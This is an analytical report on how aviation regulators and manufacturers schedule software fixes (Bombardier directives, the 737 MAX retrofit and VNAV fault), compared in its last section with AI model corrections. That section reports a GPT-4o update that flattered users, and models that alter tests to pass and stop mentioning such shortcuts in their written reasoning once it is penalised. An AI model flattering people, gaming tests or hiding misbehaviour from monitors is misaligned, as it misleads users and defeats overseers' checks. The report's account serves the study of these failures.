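A report of trouble with the display software prompted the Canadian directive, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes AD Affecting 734 U.S.-Registered Bombardier Jets*. Transport Canada's directive does not date that report, so the time Bombardier took to investigate and write the correction is unknown. The later dates are clearer:

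| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Bombardier issues bulletins for installing version 5.9 |
| 25 March 2026 | Transport Canada issues its directive |
| 8 April 2026 | The Canadian directive takes effect |
| 27 November 2026 | The FAA publishes its proposal |
| 11 January 2027 | US comment period closes |
| Mid-2027 (projected) | The FAA's final rule takes effect |
| 8 April 2031 | Canadian deadline |
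| Mid-2032 (projected) | US deadline |

The projected dates are based on how long the FAA took with a recent directive for another Bombardier jet, the BD-100. Transport Canada issued its directive for that aircraft on 12 November 2024. The FAA published its proposal 232 days later, on 2 July 2025, and its final rule 203 days after that, on 21 January 2026. For the Global jets, the FAA's proposal came 247 days after the Canadian directive.

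The FAA took 14 months to turn its proposal on the 787's generator software into a final rule, but only 104 days to do the same for the MAX return-to-service directive, when the whole fleet was grounded. These cases are too few to give a reliable average. But even if the FAA adopted the Bombardier rule the day after comments closed, the five-year period would run into January 2032.

Owners could get the corrected software before any authority ordered them to install it. The compliance period accounts for five of the roughly six and a half years between Bombardier's bulletins and the projected US deadline. Shortening that period could bring the deadline forward by years, while approving the directive faster would bring it forward by months. A shorter compliance period would, however, mean taking aircraft out of service at less convenient times.

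The FAA estimates the cost at $35,618 per aircraft, or about $26.1 million for the 734 jets on the US register. The work takes about 16 hours, according to *龐巴迪商務機HUD恐現錯誤資訊 美擬強制更新軟體* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. At the $85 an hour that the FAA used for the A320 rollback, labor would come to $1,360, so nearly all of the cost is presumably for the software and any parts. Bombardier has indicated that its warranties may cover some or all of the bill, but an owner without that cover has a good reason to wait for the deadline.

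### Faster ways to the same order

The Canadian order applied to European owners more than seven months before the FAA published its proposal. EASA's *Where can I obtain information about Alternative Methods of Compliance* explains that the EU automatically adopts directives from the country responsible for an aircraft's design on the day they take effect there, unless EASA decides otherwise. The FAA instead reviews each foreign directive and decides for itself whether the condition is unsafe.

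The separate US process has so far changed little for the Global jets. The FAA would adopt most of the Canadian directive but drop a requirement to send certain information to Bombardier. Independent review is easier to justify for a new design, as the history of MCAS shows, because approving a design too readily may let in a danger. Adopting a foreign directive too readily will more often impose an unnecessary expense. A second review still has some value because a bad software update could do harm, but owners could begin the work while the FAA carried out that review.

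The FAA can also act quickly under its own rules. On the day it published the Bombardier proposal, it issued a directive for the Airbus A220 after engines stalled on the ground in freezing fog. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026) adds a prohibition to the flight manual for certain freezing fog conditions. It takes effect on 14 December, 17 days after publication. The public can comment on both measures until 11 January, when the A220 directive will have been in force for four weeks.

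To skip prior public comment, the FAA must explain why waiting would add to the danger. The compliance deadline must reflect that urgency, or the agency must justify the hurry with other facts. Slow work by its own staff is not a valid reason. A five-year compliance period is hard to reconcile with a claim of urgency, so the fixes with the longest deadlines also tend to go through the slowest procedure.

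### A retrofit ordered by Congress

An ordinary directive was poorly suited to requiring the next round of improvements to the MAX, because the FAA would have had to find an unsafe condition, and in 2020 it had concluded that the corrected aircraft was safe. Congress can require a change without such a finding.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews interact with aircraft systems. It also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew alerting system, which distinguishes urgent warnings from lesser ones and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737's older system does not meet that standard, so Boeing had two years to finish certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, with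 that system.

It missed the deadline, and Congress changed the law in December 2022. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the alerting requirement now applies only if the manufacturer applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020. Boeing had applied for both models before then. In exchange, Congress required two improvements, or their equivalents, on every MAX, including those already in service:

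- a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system," which checks the sensor data for errors
- a means for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings

Both deadlines run from the date the FAA approved the MAX 10. One year after that approval, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the improvements. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029, the second almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

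### How the enhanced system works

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. When they disagree, the software developed during the grounding cannot identify which one is wrong. Boeing's engineers compared each vane's behavior with that expected of a working vane at that point in the flight, rather than adding the third source of data that critics wanted.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the situations that the system's five monitors check:

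| Situation | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|
| The nose rises at takeoff | A working vane briefly turns to a high value |
| The aircraft gains enough speed after takeoff | A working vane settles near zero |
| A bird or other object hits the vane | A damaged vane may jump to a very high value and lose its heating current |

If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" on their main displays, along with whether the left or right vane failed, so they no longer have to work through a long checklist to find the fault. On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty left vane read about 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after takeoff. This kind of monitor could have rejected that reading before it corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays or triggered false warnings.

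Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737, found every case of a failed vane, and concluded that the new monitors would have caught them all. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own result, and past failures are an easier test than failures nobody has seen. Boeing's account also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that rejects a healthy vane would deprive other systems of good data.

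The second improvement is for errors that get past the monitors. In both crashes a false reading set off the stick shaker, which kept vibrating the control column while the pilots tried to work out what was wrong. A new switch lets pilots turn the shaker off. Canada's regulator insisted on this switch when it cleared the MAX to fly again. Europe's regulator settled for a cap that makes the stick shaker's circuit breaker easier to pull, according to AirInsight's *EASA endorses FAA modifications adding only minor additional restrictions*.

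A dedicated switch largely addresses the objection that pulling breakers can have unintended effects, but a crew could still silence a genuine stall warning. The "AOA FAIL" alert should reduce that risk by giving pilots a reason to distrust the warning before they use the switch.

### The dispute over the waiver

Boeing's main argument for the waiver was that pilots should find the same cockpit in every MAX. Crews often move between models, and a pilot trained on the MAX 8 might respond wrongly to unfamiliar alerts in a MAX 10. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, also said in July 2022 that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the alerting system. Supporters could add that the older system had a good record on the previous 737, which the FAA had already accepted as a reason not to require a new system.

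Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed the waiver, as did the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines pilots. The union argued that modern alerts would reduce confusion when several systems fail at once, which the crews of both lost aircraft had faced. Opponents also argued that a safety law should not be relaxed just because the company it was meant to constrain had missed the law's deadline. Every MAX 10 that enters service may fly for decades with the older alerting system.

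The argument for a common cockpit has some force, since mixed fleets create training problems. But a manufacturer can use the same argument against almost any improvement to an old design. If a new model must match the existing ones, and nobody requires changes to the existing ones, the cockpit never improves. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, pressed for the retrofit as a condition of the waiver. That condition partly solved the problem by requiring the same improvements on old and new aircraft, so pilots would not have to switch between different systems indefinitely.

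In effect, Congress gave up a broad protection on two new models for a narrower one on the whole fleet. The enhanced system deals with false angle-of-attack readings, the failure that began both accidents, which killed 346 people. It won't help a crew rank the warnings from other failures, such as an electrical fault. But the retrofit reaches many more aircraft than the original law, which would have done nothing for the MAX 8s and MAX 9s already carrying passengers. The MAX 10 accounts for only a little over 30 percent of Boeing's outstanding MAX orders.

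The law achieved less than that comparison suggests, because Boeing had already agreed with EASA to improve the angle-of-attack data and retrofit existing aircraft. Congress mainly added a legal deadline in the United States, after which aircraft without the changes may not fly.

### A deadline tied to another aircraft

The bargain's weakness was that both deadlines ran from the FAA's approval of the MAX 10, which had no effect on the safety of the MAX 8. Until that approval, airlines had no US deadline for the retrofit. If Boeing had canceled the MAX 10, as Calhoun had suggested it might, neither deadline would have taken effect.

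Unrelated faults could therefore postpone the retrofit across the fleet. Boeing had to fix an engine anti-ice system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 that could overheat and damage the engine housing. The company asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 before a permanent fix was ready, then withdrew the request in early 2024. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, says the withdrawal came days after she met with Calhoun and urged it. Refusing a shortcut for one safety problem was reasonable, but under the 2022 law a delay to the MAX 10 also gave airlines longer to fly without the enhanced system. In the fall of 2026 the FAA still had to decide whether a navigation software defect should delay the MAX 10.

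The delay caused by the link is hard to measure. According to Boeing, the enhanced system had passed all its certification tests by 15 June 2026. If the law had counted the deadlines from that date, they would fall about four months earlier. The delay may be longer if Boeing could have finished the system sooner as a separate project. However, the system was part of the MAX 10's design, and Boeing's 1,555 orders for that aircraft gave it a much stronger incentive to finish than a retrofit for aircraft it had already sold.

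A fixed date would also have caused problems. If the three-year period had begun when the law passed, it would have ended in December 2025, when the FAA was still evaluating the design. Congress would then have had to ground the fleet over an improvement that regulators did not consider essential, or grant another waiver. It had just shown that it would move a fixed deadline when Boeing could not meet it. A law could avoid both problems by starting the retrofit period when the FAA approves the improvement itself, on whichever model comes first, and by setting a final date in case the FAA never approves it.

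The other models still need engineering work after the MAX 10 is approved. Under its plan, the FAA must also evaluate and certify the changes for those models and monitor whether Boeing provides instructions in time for airlines to do the work. The October 2029 deadline stays the same if these steps run late, so each month they take leaves airlines one less month to modify their aircraft.

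## Fixes that no directive requires

The FAA must find an unsafe condition before it can order a fix. For any other defect, the manufacturer decides when to release a fix and each airline decides whether to install it. Two defects in the 737 MAX show how long such fixes can be delayed. One disabled a cockpit alert on most of the fleet, and the other can interrupt automatic guidance after pilots abandon a landing.

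### The alert that did not work

Boeing designed the MAX to display the words "AOA DISAGREE" if its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The FAA approved the alert as a standard feature, but the display software from Boeing's supplier tied it to an angle-of-attack gauge that airlines could buy as an option. The alert could never appear on aircraft without the gauge, which made up more than 80 percent of the fleet according to the House committee's 2020 report.

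Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, within months of the first MAX deliveries. The company said in May 2019 that its specialists had concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the fix could wait for the next planned display update. The House committee found that Boeing had scheduled that update for 2020, to coincide with the introduction of the MAX 10. Until the Lion Air crash, Boeing kept delivering aircraft without a working alert and did not tell the FAA or the airlines.

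Boeing told the FAA about the mistake in November 2018, more than a year after finding it. In a bulletin to airlines that month, Boeing noted in parentheses that the alert depended on the optional gauge. The FAA's review board rated the defect as low risk, though the agency later said that earlier notice would have helped prevent confusion. Boeing reviewed the matter again in December 2018 and reached the same conclusion as before.

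The Indonesian investigators nevertheless listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The aircraft's sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on the accident flight and on the flight the evening before. The earlier crew landed safely and reported the symptoms, including disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. Mechanics worked on those symptoms and left the miscalibrated sensor in place. If the alert had appeared, the crew could have reported it, and the mechanics would have had a direct reason to check the sensors.

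The alert might not have helped the pilots on the accident flight. It would have told them that the sensors disagreed, but not that MCAS was using the false reading to push the nose down. Boeing's judgment that a crew could fly safely without the alert was therefore defensible. But Boeing underestimated the alert's importance, because it gave too little weight to the alert's value to mechanics and to the chance that another undiscovered fault would make it useful.

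The aircraft also did not match their approved design. The FAA later told Congress that its rules did not require such an alert, but that once Boeing included it in the design, it had to work on every MAX.

Airlines received the correction as part of the display software that the November 2020 directive required. By then the grounding had removed one reason to postpone small fixes, since installing them no longer took aircraft out of service.

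### Losing vertical guidance after a missed approach

In November 2024 the Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about a fault in the 737's flight management computer, which stores the planned route and guides the autopilot along it. The fault affects vertical navigation (VNAV), the mode that manages climbs and descents. It occurs in versions U14 and U14.1 of the software, which GE Aerospace develops.

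The fault can arise after a missed approach, when pilots abandon a landing and climb away to try again. VNAV can disconnect if they change the route already stored in the computer for this, as Johnsson (2026) explained in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*. The autopilot then controls the aircraft's pitch in a simpler mode. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, this happens only in rare circumstances, when the crew has been flying a precision approach with the autopilot on. Pilots must then restore VNAV or manage the climb with less automation, at a fairly low altitude and possibly in bad weather.

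Boeing first concluded that WestJet's report did not meet its standard for a safety review, according to TechSpot's *Southwest and United don't want Boeing's newest 737 MAX software* (2026). In late August 2026, 21 months after the report, Boeing notified all 737 operators of the problem and said it did not consider it a safety risk. In the notice, it promised more guidance by November and a software update in early 2028. Boeing later said it was trying to bring both dates forward. It also began a formal safety review and shared the results with the FAA.

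Accounts differ on how WestJet discovered the fault. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, wrote that it first appeared in operation. *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, a second-hand account in The Jerusalem Post, says it appeared on a test flight. A test flight would fit better with WestJet's statement that it had experienced no problems in service.

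| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | GE delivers version U13 for the MAX |
| February 2022 | Boeing introduces U14.1 on new aircraft |
| November 2024 | WestJet reports the fault to Boeing |
| May 2026 | Boeing's schedule places the next update, U14.2, in early 2028 |
| August 2026 | Boeing notifies all 737 operators; the FAA certifies the MAX 7 with the newer software |
| 26 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the fault |
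| 28 September 2026 | The FAA says it will delay certifying the MAX 10 |
| 2 October 2026 | The FAA's review board finds no safety concern |
| 20 October 2026 | The FAA certifies the MAX 10 |
| Early 2028 | Boeing's target date for the correction |

### What the FAA's board decided

The FAA decided quickly once the fault became public. On 28 September its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency would delay certifying the MAX 10 until it was satisfied, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026). Boeing's shares fell 6.9 percent that day. The Corrective Action Review Board met on 2 October, six days after the newspaper report and almost two years after WestJet's report.

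The board concluded that the fault was not a safety concern because pilots keep full control of the aircraft and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous." In TARAM's terms, the board judged that a VNAV disconnect has a very low conditional probability of leading to an accident, even if disconnects are fairly frequent. The FAA planned to send airlines and foreign regulators an advisory Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin and said it would consider further action if it received new information.

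The FAA has treated other faults in 737 guidance software as more serious. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737–300, –400, –500, –600, –700, –700C, –800* (2005) required new flight management software after a single operator reported shifts in the computer's map on several aircraft. The FAA also ordered updated autopilot software after reports that 737s did not correctly follow the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. According to the US Department of Transportation, the agency also prohibited crews from selecting certain runways on 737s with particular software, and Boeing later developed a correction.

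A misplaced map or a poorly followed glideslope can put an aircraft somewhere its crew does not expect. When VNAV disconnects, the crew loses some help but can see that this has happened. This difference makes the board's decision plausible. Bedford drew a similar contrast with MCAS, which acted against the pilots' control inputs.

But like the 2018 directive, the decision depends on how crews respond. WestJet said that its procedures and training covered such an event, and three of its MAX pilots told Reuters that they knew of no problems with the software during missed approaches. This is only modest support for the decision, because missed approaches are rare. The wider fleet's record was also hard to interpret, because in late September Boeing was still trying to find out how many of the roughly 2,400 MAX 8s and MAX 9s in service had the affected software. Airlines do not have to tell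 the manufacturer when they update it.

The board's finding also does not justify Boeing's first decision, in 2024, not to begin a safety review. That decision left the evidence for treating the fault as minor largely unexamined for 21 months. A manufacturer that screens out a report this way can also keep it from reaching the FAA's specialists.

### Why US airlines stayed on software from 2017

Alaska, American, Southwest and United said in September 2026 that none of their active MAXs used the affected versions. Most of their aircraft presumably ran U13, which GE delivered in March 2017 as standard equipment for the MAX, according to GE Aviation's *FMS advancements to improve performance, reduce environmental impact* (2017).

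The airlines knew about problems with the newer software well before Boeing's August notice. Ostrower reported that they had avoided installing it for years because of numerous glitches, including the missed-approach fault. U13 had its own problems, but the airlines called it the "lesser of the two evils," according to The Jerusalem Post. No directive required the newer version, so they could keep U13, whose faults their crews already knew.

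Airlines that stayed on U13 also went without the improvements in U14.1. That release corrected problems with the text messages that pilots exchange with air traffic controllers and let the head-up display use the runway's glideslope angle. An airline could not install these changes without the parts of the release it distrusted.

Releasing fixes separately would let airlines accept or refuse each one, but it would make testing harder. Ten optional fixes would create 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions of the software. Engineers could not assume that all of them worked equally well, because one change can affect another. A single release gives manufacturers one combination to test, but airlines must accept or refuse all of it.

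Boeing told airlines that they could go back to the earlier software. Southwest and United asked Boeing to deliver their new MAXs with that version, and United said it was not accepting aircraft with the version under review. Boeing continued deliveries by returning new aircraft to the earlier software, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026).

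### Why newer models may be unable to go back

A rollback is simplest on the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which can use either version. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 currently run only on U14 and its successors. A newly built aircraft must generally match the configuration that the FAA approved, so Boeing cannot load U13 onto a MAX 7 just because Southwest prefers it. In late September it was unclear whether Southwest could receive its MAX 7s with the older software.

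Boeing would probably have to ask the FAA to approve U13 as a design change for those models and show that it works on them, even though other models have used it for years. Most of the aircraft in the A320 rollback did not need this step.

Hardware is another obstacle. *Boeing Avionics Updates* (Jirucha and Matyas, 2026), a presentation from May, lists a new flight management computer called C2 for release on the MAX in June 2026. C2 requires U14 or later and is not interchangeable with the earlier C1 computer. A MAX with C2 computers, even a MAX 8, therefore could not return to U13 through a software change alone.

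The rule about matching the approved configuration is meant to stop manufacturers from delivering combinations of hardware and software that nobody has assessed. Boeing broke the same rule when it delivered MAXs without a working AOA DISAGREE alert, but the FAA could not enforce it without knowing about the fault. In 2026 the rule required the approved software even though some customers considered an older version better.

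United has 167 firm orders for the MAX 10, more than any other airline. If United keeps refusing the affected software and no other approved version is available, it will have to wait for the correction. This gives Boeing a commercial reason to hurry even without a directive. The pressure is weaker because WestJet, which will receive the first MAX 10, does not regard the fault as a safety concern.

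The MAX 10's approval process has continued without the permanent fix. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, that Canadian and European regulators were in the final stages of validating the aircraft. Transport Canada had been conducting flight tests near Seattle and expected to finish its work in early 2027. If deliveries follow soon afterward and the correction arrives on its original date, the first MAX 10s could carry passengers with the fault for most of a year.

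### Why the correction may wait until 2028

The planned date is more than three years after WestJet's report. Part of the wait is due to low priority, since Boeing did not consider the report worth a safety review and no regulator had set a deadline. An urgent fix could have come sooner. Boeing's corrected software for the 787's generators was ready eight months after the FAA ordered restarts.

The release schedule probably explains much of the rest of the delay. In May 2026, three months before Boeing's notice to operators, Jirucha and Matyas listed U14.2 as the next planned update to GE's 737 software, targeted for the first quarter of 2028. They described it as a package of message fixes and proposed new functions, and did not list the missed-approach fault. In its notice, Boeing promised the correction for early 2028. The matching dates suggest that Boeing added the correction to a release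 it was already planning.

Such releases are infrequent. Boeing issued the bulletin for U14.1 on the MAX in May 2022, so more than five and a half years would separate it from U14.2. Other Boeing aircraft also receive their fixes in large groups:

| Release | Contents | Progress, as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 757/767 flight management, BP11 | A fault in displaying old messages and 17 other "must-fix" problems | Certification flight test in November 2022; bulletins in October and November 2023 |
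| Boeing 747 flight management, BP4.1 | 19 high-priority problems | Certification flight tests finished in February 2025; release expected in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Boeing 787 communications, BPv7 | New functions and fixes for at least nine listed problems | Work began in the third quarter of 2023; bulletin expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The labels "must-fix" and "high-priority" indicate that manufacturers bundle fixes for serious faults, not only trivial ones. Boeing relied on a procedure for switching off the power to handle the old-message fault on the 757 and 767, and the procedure was to remain in use until six months after the bulletins.

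The missed-approach fault might need only a short edit, or engineers might have to change how the computer rebuilds a route in flight. Bedford suggested that GE might correct the fault much more quickly because of the attention it had received, but he did not know whether that meant days, weeks or months. Boeing was still developing the permanent change in early October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*).

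The evidence that approval causes delays is indirect. In the 757/767 release, about 11 months passed between the certification flight test and the first bulletins, and the 747 release was due at least 16 months after its certification flights. Those months could include FAA review, but also further corrections, paperwork and preparation for installation. Approval may also encourage bundling fixes together, since much of the cost of rechecking software is the same for one fix or many. But neither Boeing's schedule nor the reported contents of its notice gives certification as the reason for the 2028 date.

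### The case for leaving minor defects alone

Every software change can introduce a new fault, and an update caused the missed-approach defect. If a fault is rare, obvious to the crew and easy to manage, an urgent correction could do more harm than the fault. Waiting for a scheduled release gives engineers time to test the correction together with the other changes.

Small fixes also take up engineers' and regulators' time that could go to more important work. Installation takes time too. An earlier update to the 787's communications software took six hours of labor per aircraft. If the 18 fixes in the 757/767 release had each taken that long, installing them separately would have required 108 hours per aircraft instead of six. Mechanics could also have loaded the wrong version during any of the 18 installations.

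Requiring manufacturers to fix every known fault promptly might make them less willing to record faults. Letting them leave some unfixed makes it easier for them to be open about what they find, provided they tell the software's users.

In both MAX cases, the argument for waiting is weakest for disclosure, because Boeing could have told airlines about the missing alert in 2017 and the VNAV fault in 2024 without changing any code. Airlines could then have adjusted their procedures, watched for related problems or asked for different software. In September 2026, KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports* carried Boeing's statement that its notice had reinforced existing procedures for handling the fault safely, a reminder crews could have used 21 months earlier.

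Too many notices can make the important ones easy to miss, so a manufacturer has some reason to be selective. But if a defect is left uncorrected because pilots can handle it, they need to know how to recognize it.

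## How AI behavior changes differ from avionics changes

Airlines may take years to install a software fix. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change the model's behavior for all its users within hours, usually without anyone's permission, although some proposed laws would require permission. Such a change is harder to check than a change to avionics. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their behavior from their weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the models on examples. An engineer can read a line of avionics code and explain what it does, but cannot do the same with a single weight.

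### Five ways to correct a model

The quickest correction is usually to add an instruction to the system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation. A developer can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks some requests or answers. Filters do not change the model's weights, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers such safeguards separately from training.

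Further training changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The model first learns from good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The other two methods, rollback and replacement, swap the whole model. OpenAI has made GPT-6.2 Sol the default in ChatGPT and will retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026).

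| Method | Typical time | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours to write and release; longer with thorough testing | One product, but not others that use the same model |
| Filter | Probably days to weeks, depending on whether the filter needs its own training | Only the requests and answers that pass through it |
| Further training | Weeks to months; OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in just under a year | Potentially everything the model does |
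| Rollback | About a day for GPT-4o in 2025 | Everyone who uses the hosted model |
| Replacement | Months to develop; about a month's notice before GPT-5.6 retires | Everything, including behavior that users liked |

### Documents that describe intended behavior

Several AI developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a document affects a model's weights only through training, for example when the developer rewards answers that follow it. Rewriting a paragraph without further training leaves the weights unchanged. Training can also change the model while the document stays the same.

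The second case occurred in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, which was against the Model Spec. Checking only the Model Spec would not have revealed the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

Aircraft software can also depart from its requirements, but DO-178C requires links between requirements and code, which help a reviewer find where this happens. A model's weights have no such links, so the reviewer has to test how the model behaves.

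### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI released the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April, four days after the release began. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

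The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Those results are weak evidence about the combination, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, before counting larger groups. OpenAI also tested the combined model. The general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured flattery.

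Some of OpenAI's expert testers did feel that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it chose the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and changed its release process in several ways:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment.
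- Tests for flattery are part of the checks before release.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers.
- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change addresses the mistake most directly, since the testers' doubts could have stopped the update. But OpenAI adopted these rules voluntarily and decides for itself whether a release satisfies them.

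The promise to announce updates also addresses a complaint, because OpenAI had said little about what was in this one. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden system prompt before and after the rollback, and compared the two to find what had changed. Airlines do not have to investigate in this way, because a directive for a software defect usually specifies which versions to remove or install.

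### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, Anthropic had to undo three changes to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. None of them altered a model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates, all in 2026:

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default amount of reasoning, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
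| Delete old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Tell the model to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first change was a deliberate compromise that users disliked, but the second contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

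The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it concerns one bug, and Anthropic had already narrowed the search to the changes that contained it.

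The third change was an ordinary-looking instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3 percent on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it.

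Removing lines in this way resembles change impact analysis in avionics, except that Anthropic could not use a program's structure to decide which tests to repeat, so it had to run many tests to discover which abilities the line affected. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually when they might reduce the quality of the work.

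At both companies, finding the fault took longer than removing it. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes also affected different groups of users at different times, which made the decline look general and inconsistent. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, because the changes were in the products built around the models.

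### Side effects of further training

Side effects are harder to trace when developers change an AI model's weights than when engineers change avionics software. Avionics engineers can list what to recheck when components share data, but AI developers cannot make such a list because a model's weights contribute to many behaviors at once.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows one side effect across several models. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained its models to adopt by rewarding playful language. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses.

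OpenAI then compared answers that used these words with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. Yet as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that personality.

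Later training could spread the habit further because OpenAI reused some of the models' own answers as examples. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it picked up the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit, but the tendency was still in the weights. The company also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

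Extra mentions of goblins are harmless, and they were easy to count because goblins rarely appear in ordinary writing. A subtler change, such as a tendency to overstate certainty, could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

Greene describes controlled experiments on the side effects of safety training in *Google’s Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less ‘spiritual’* (2026). The team ran four experiments on three small models, with 2 billion to 9 billion weights. Safety training that discourages a model from calling itself conscious also changed how readily it attributed minds to other beings, and moved its answers away from typical human beliefs. When the researchers induced the models to say they were conscious, the answers moved back. A developer who tested only what the model wrote about itself would have missed the effect. Much larger models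 may react differently.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another experiment, which used four training games with deliberate loopholes to test whether misbehavior learned on one task carries over to others. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes could use the same skills on new tasks, and other models could learn the skills from them. The games were designed to encourage this behavior, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

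### A correction that hid the problem

Training can also make a fault less visible without removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. One common fault is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, a model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4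 percent.

Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 percent rise in signs of shortcuts meant 26 percent more shortcuts:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

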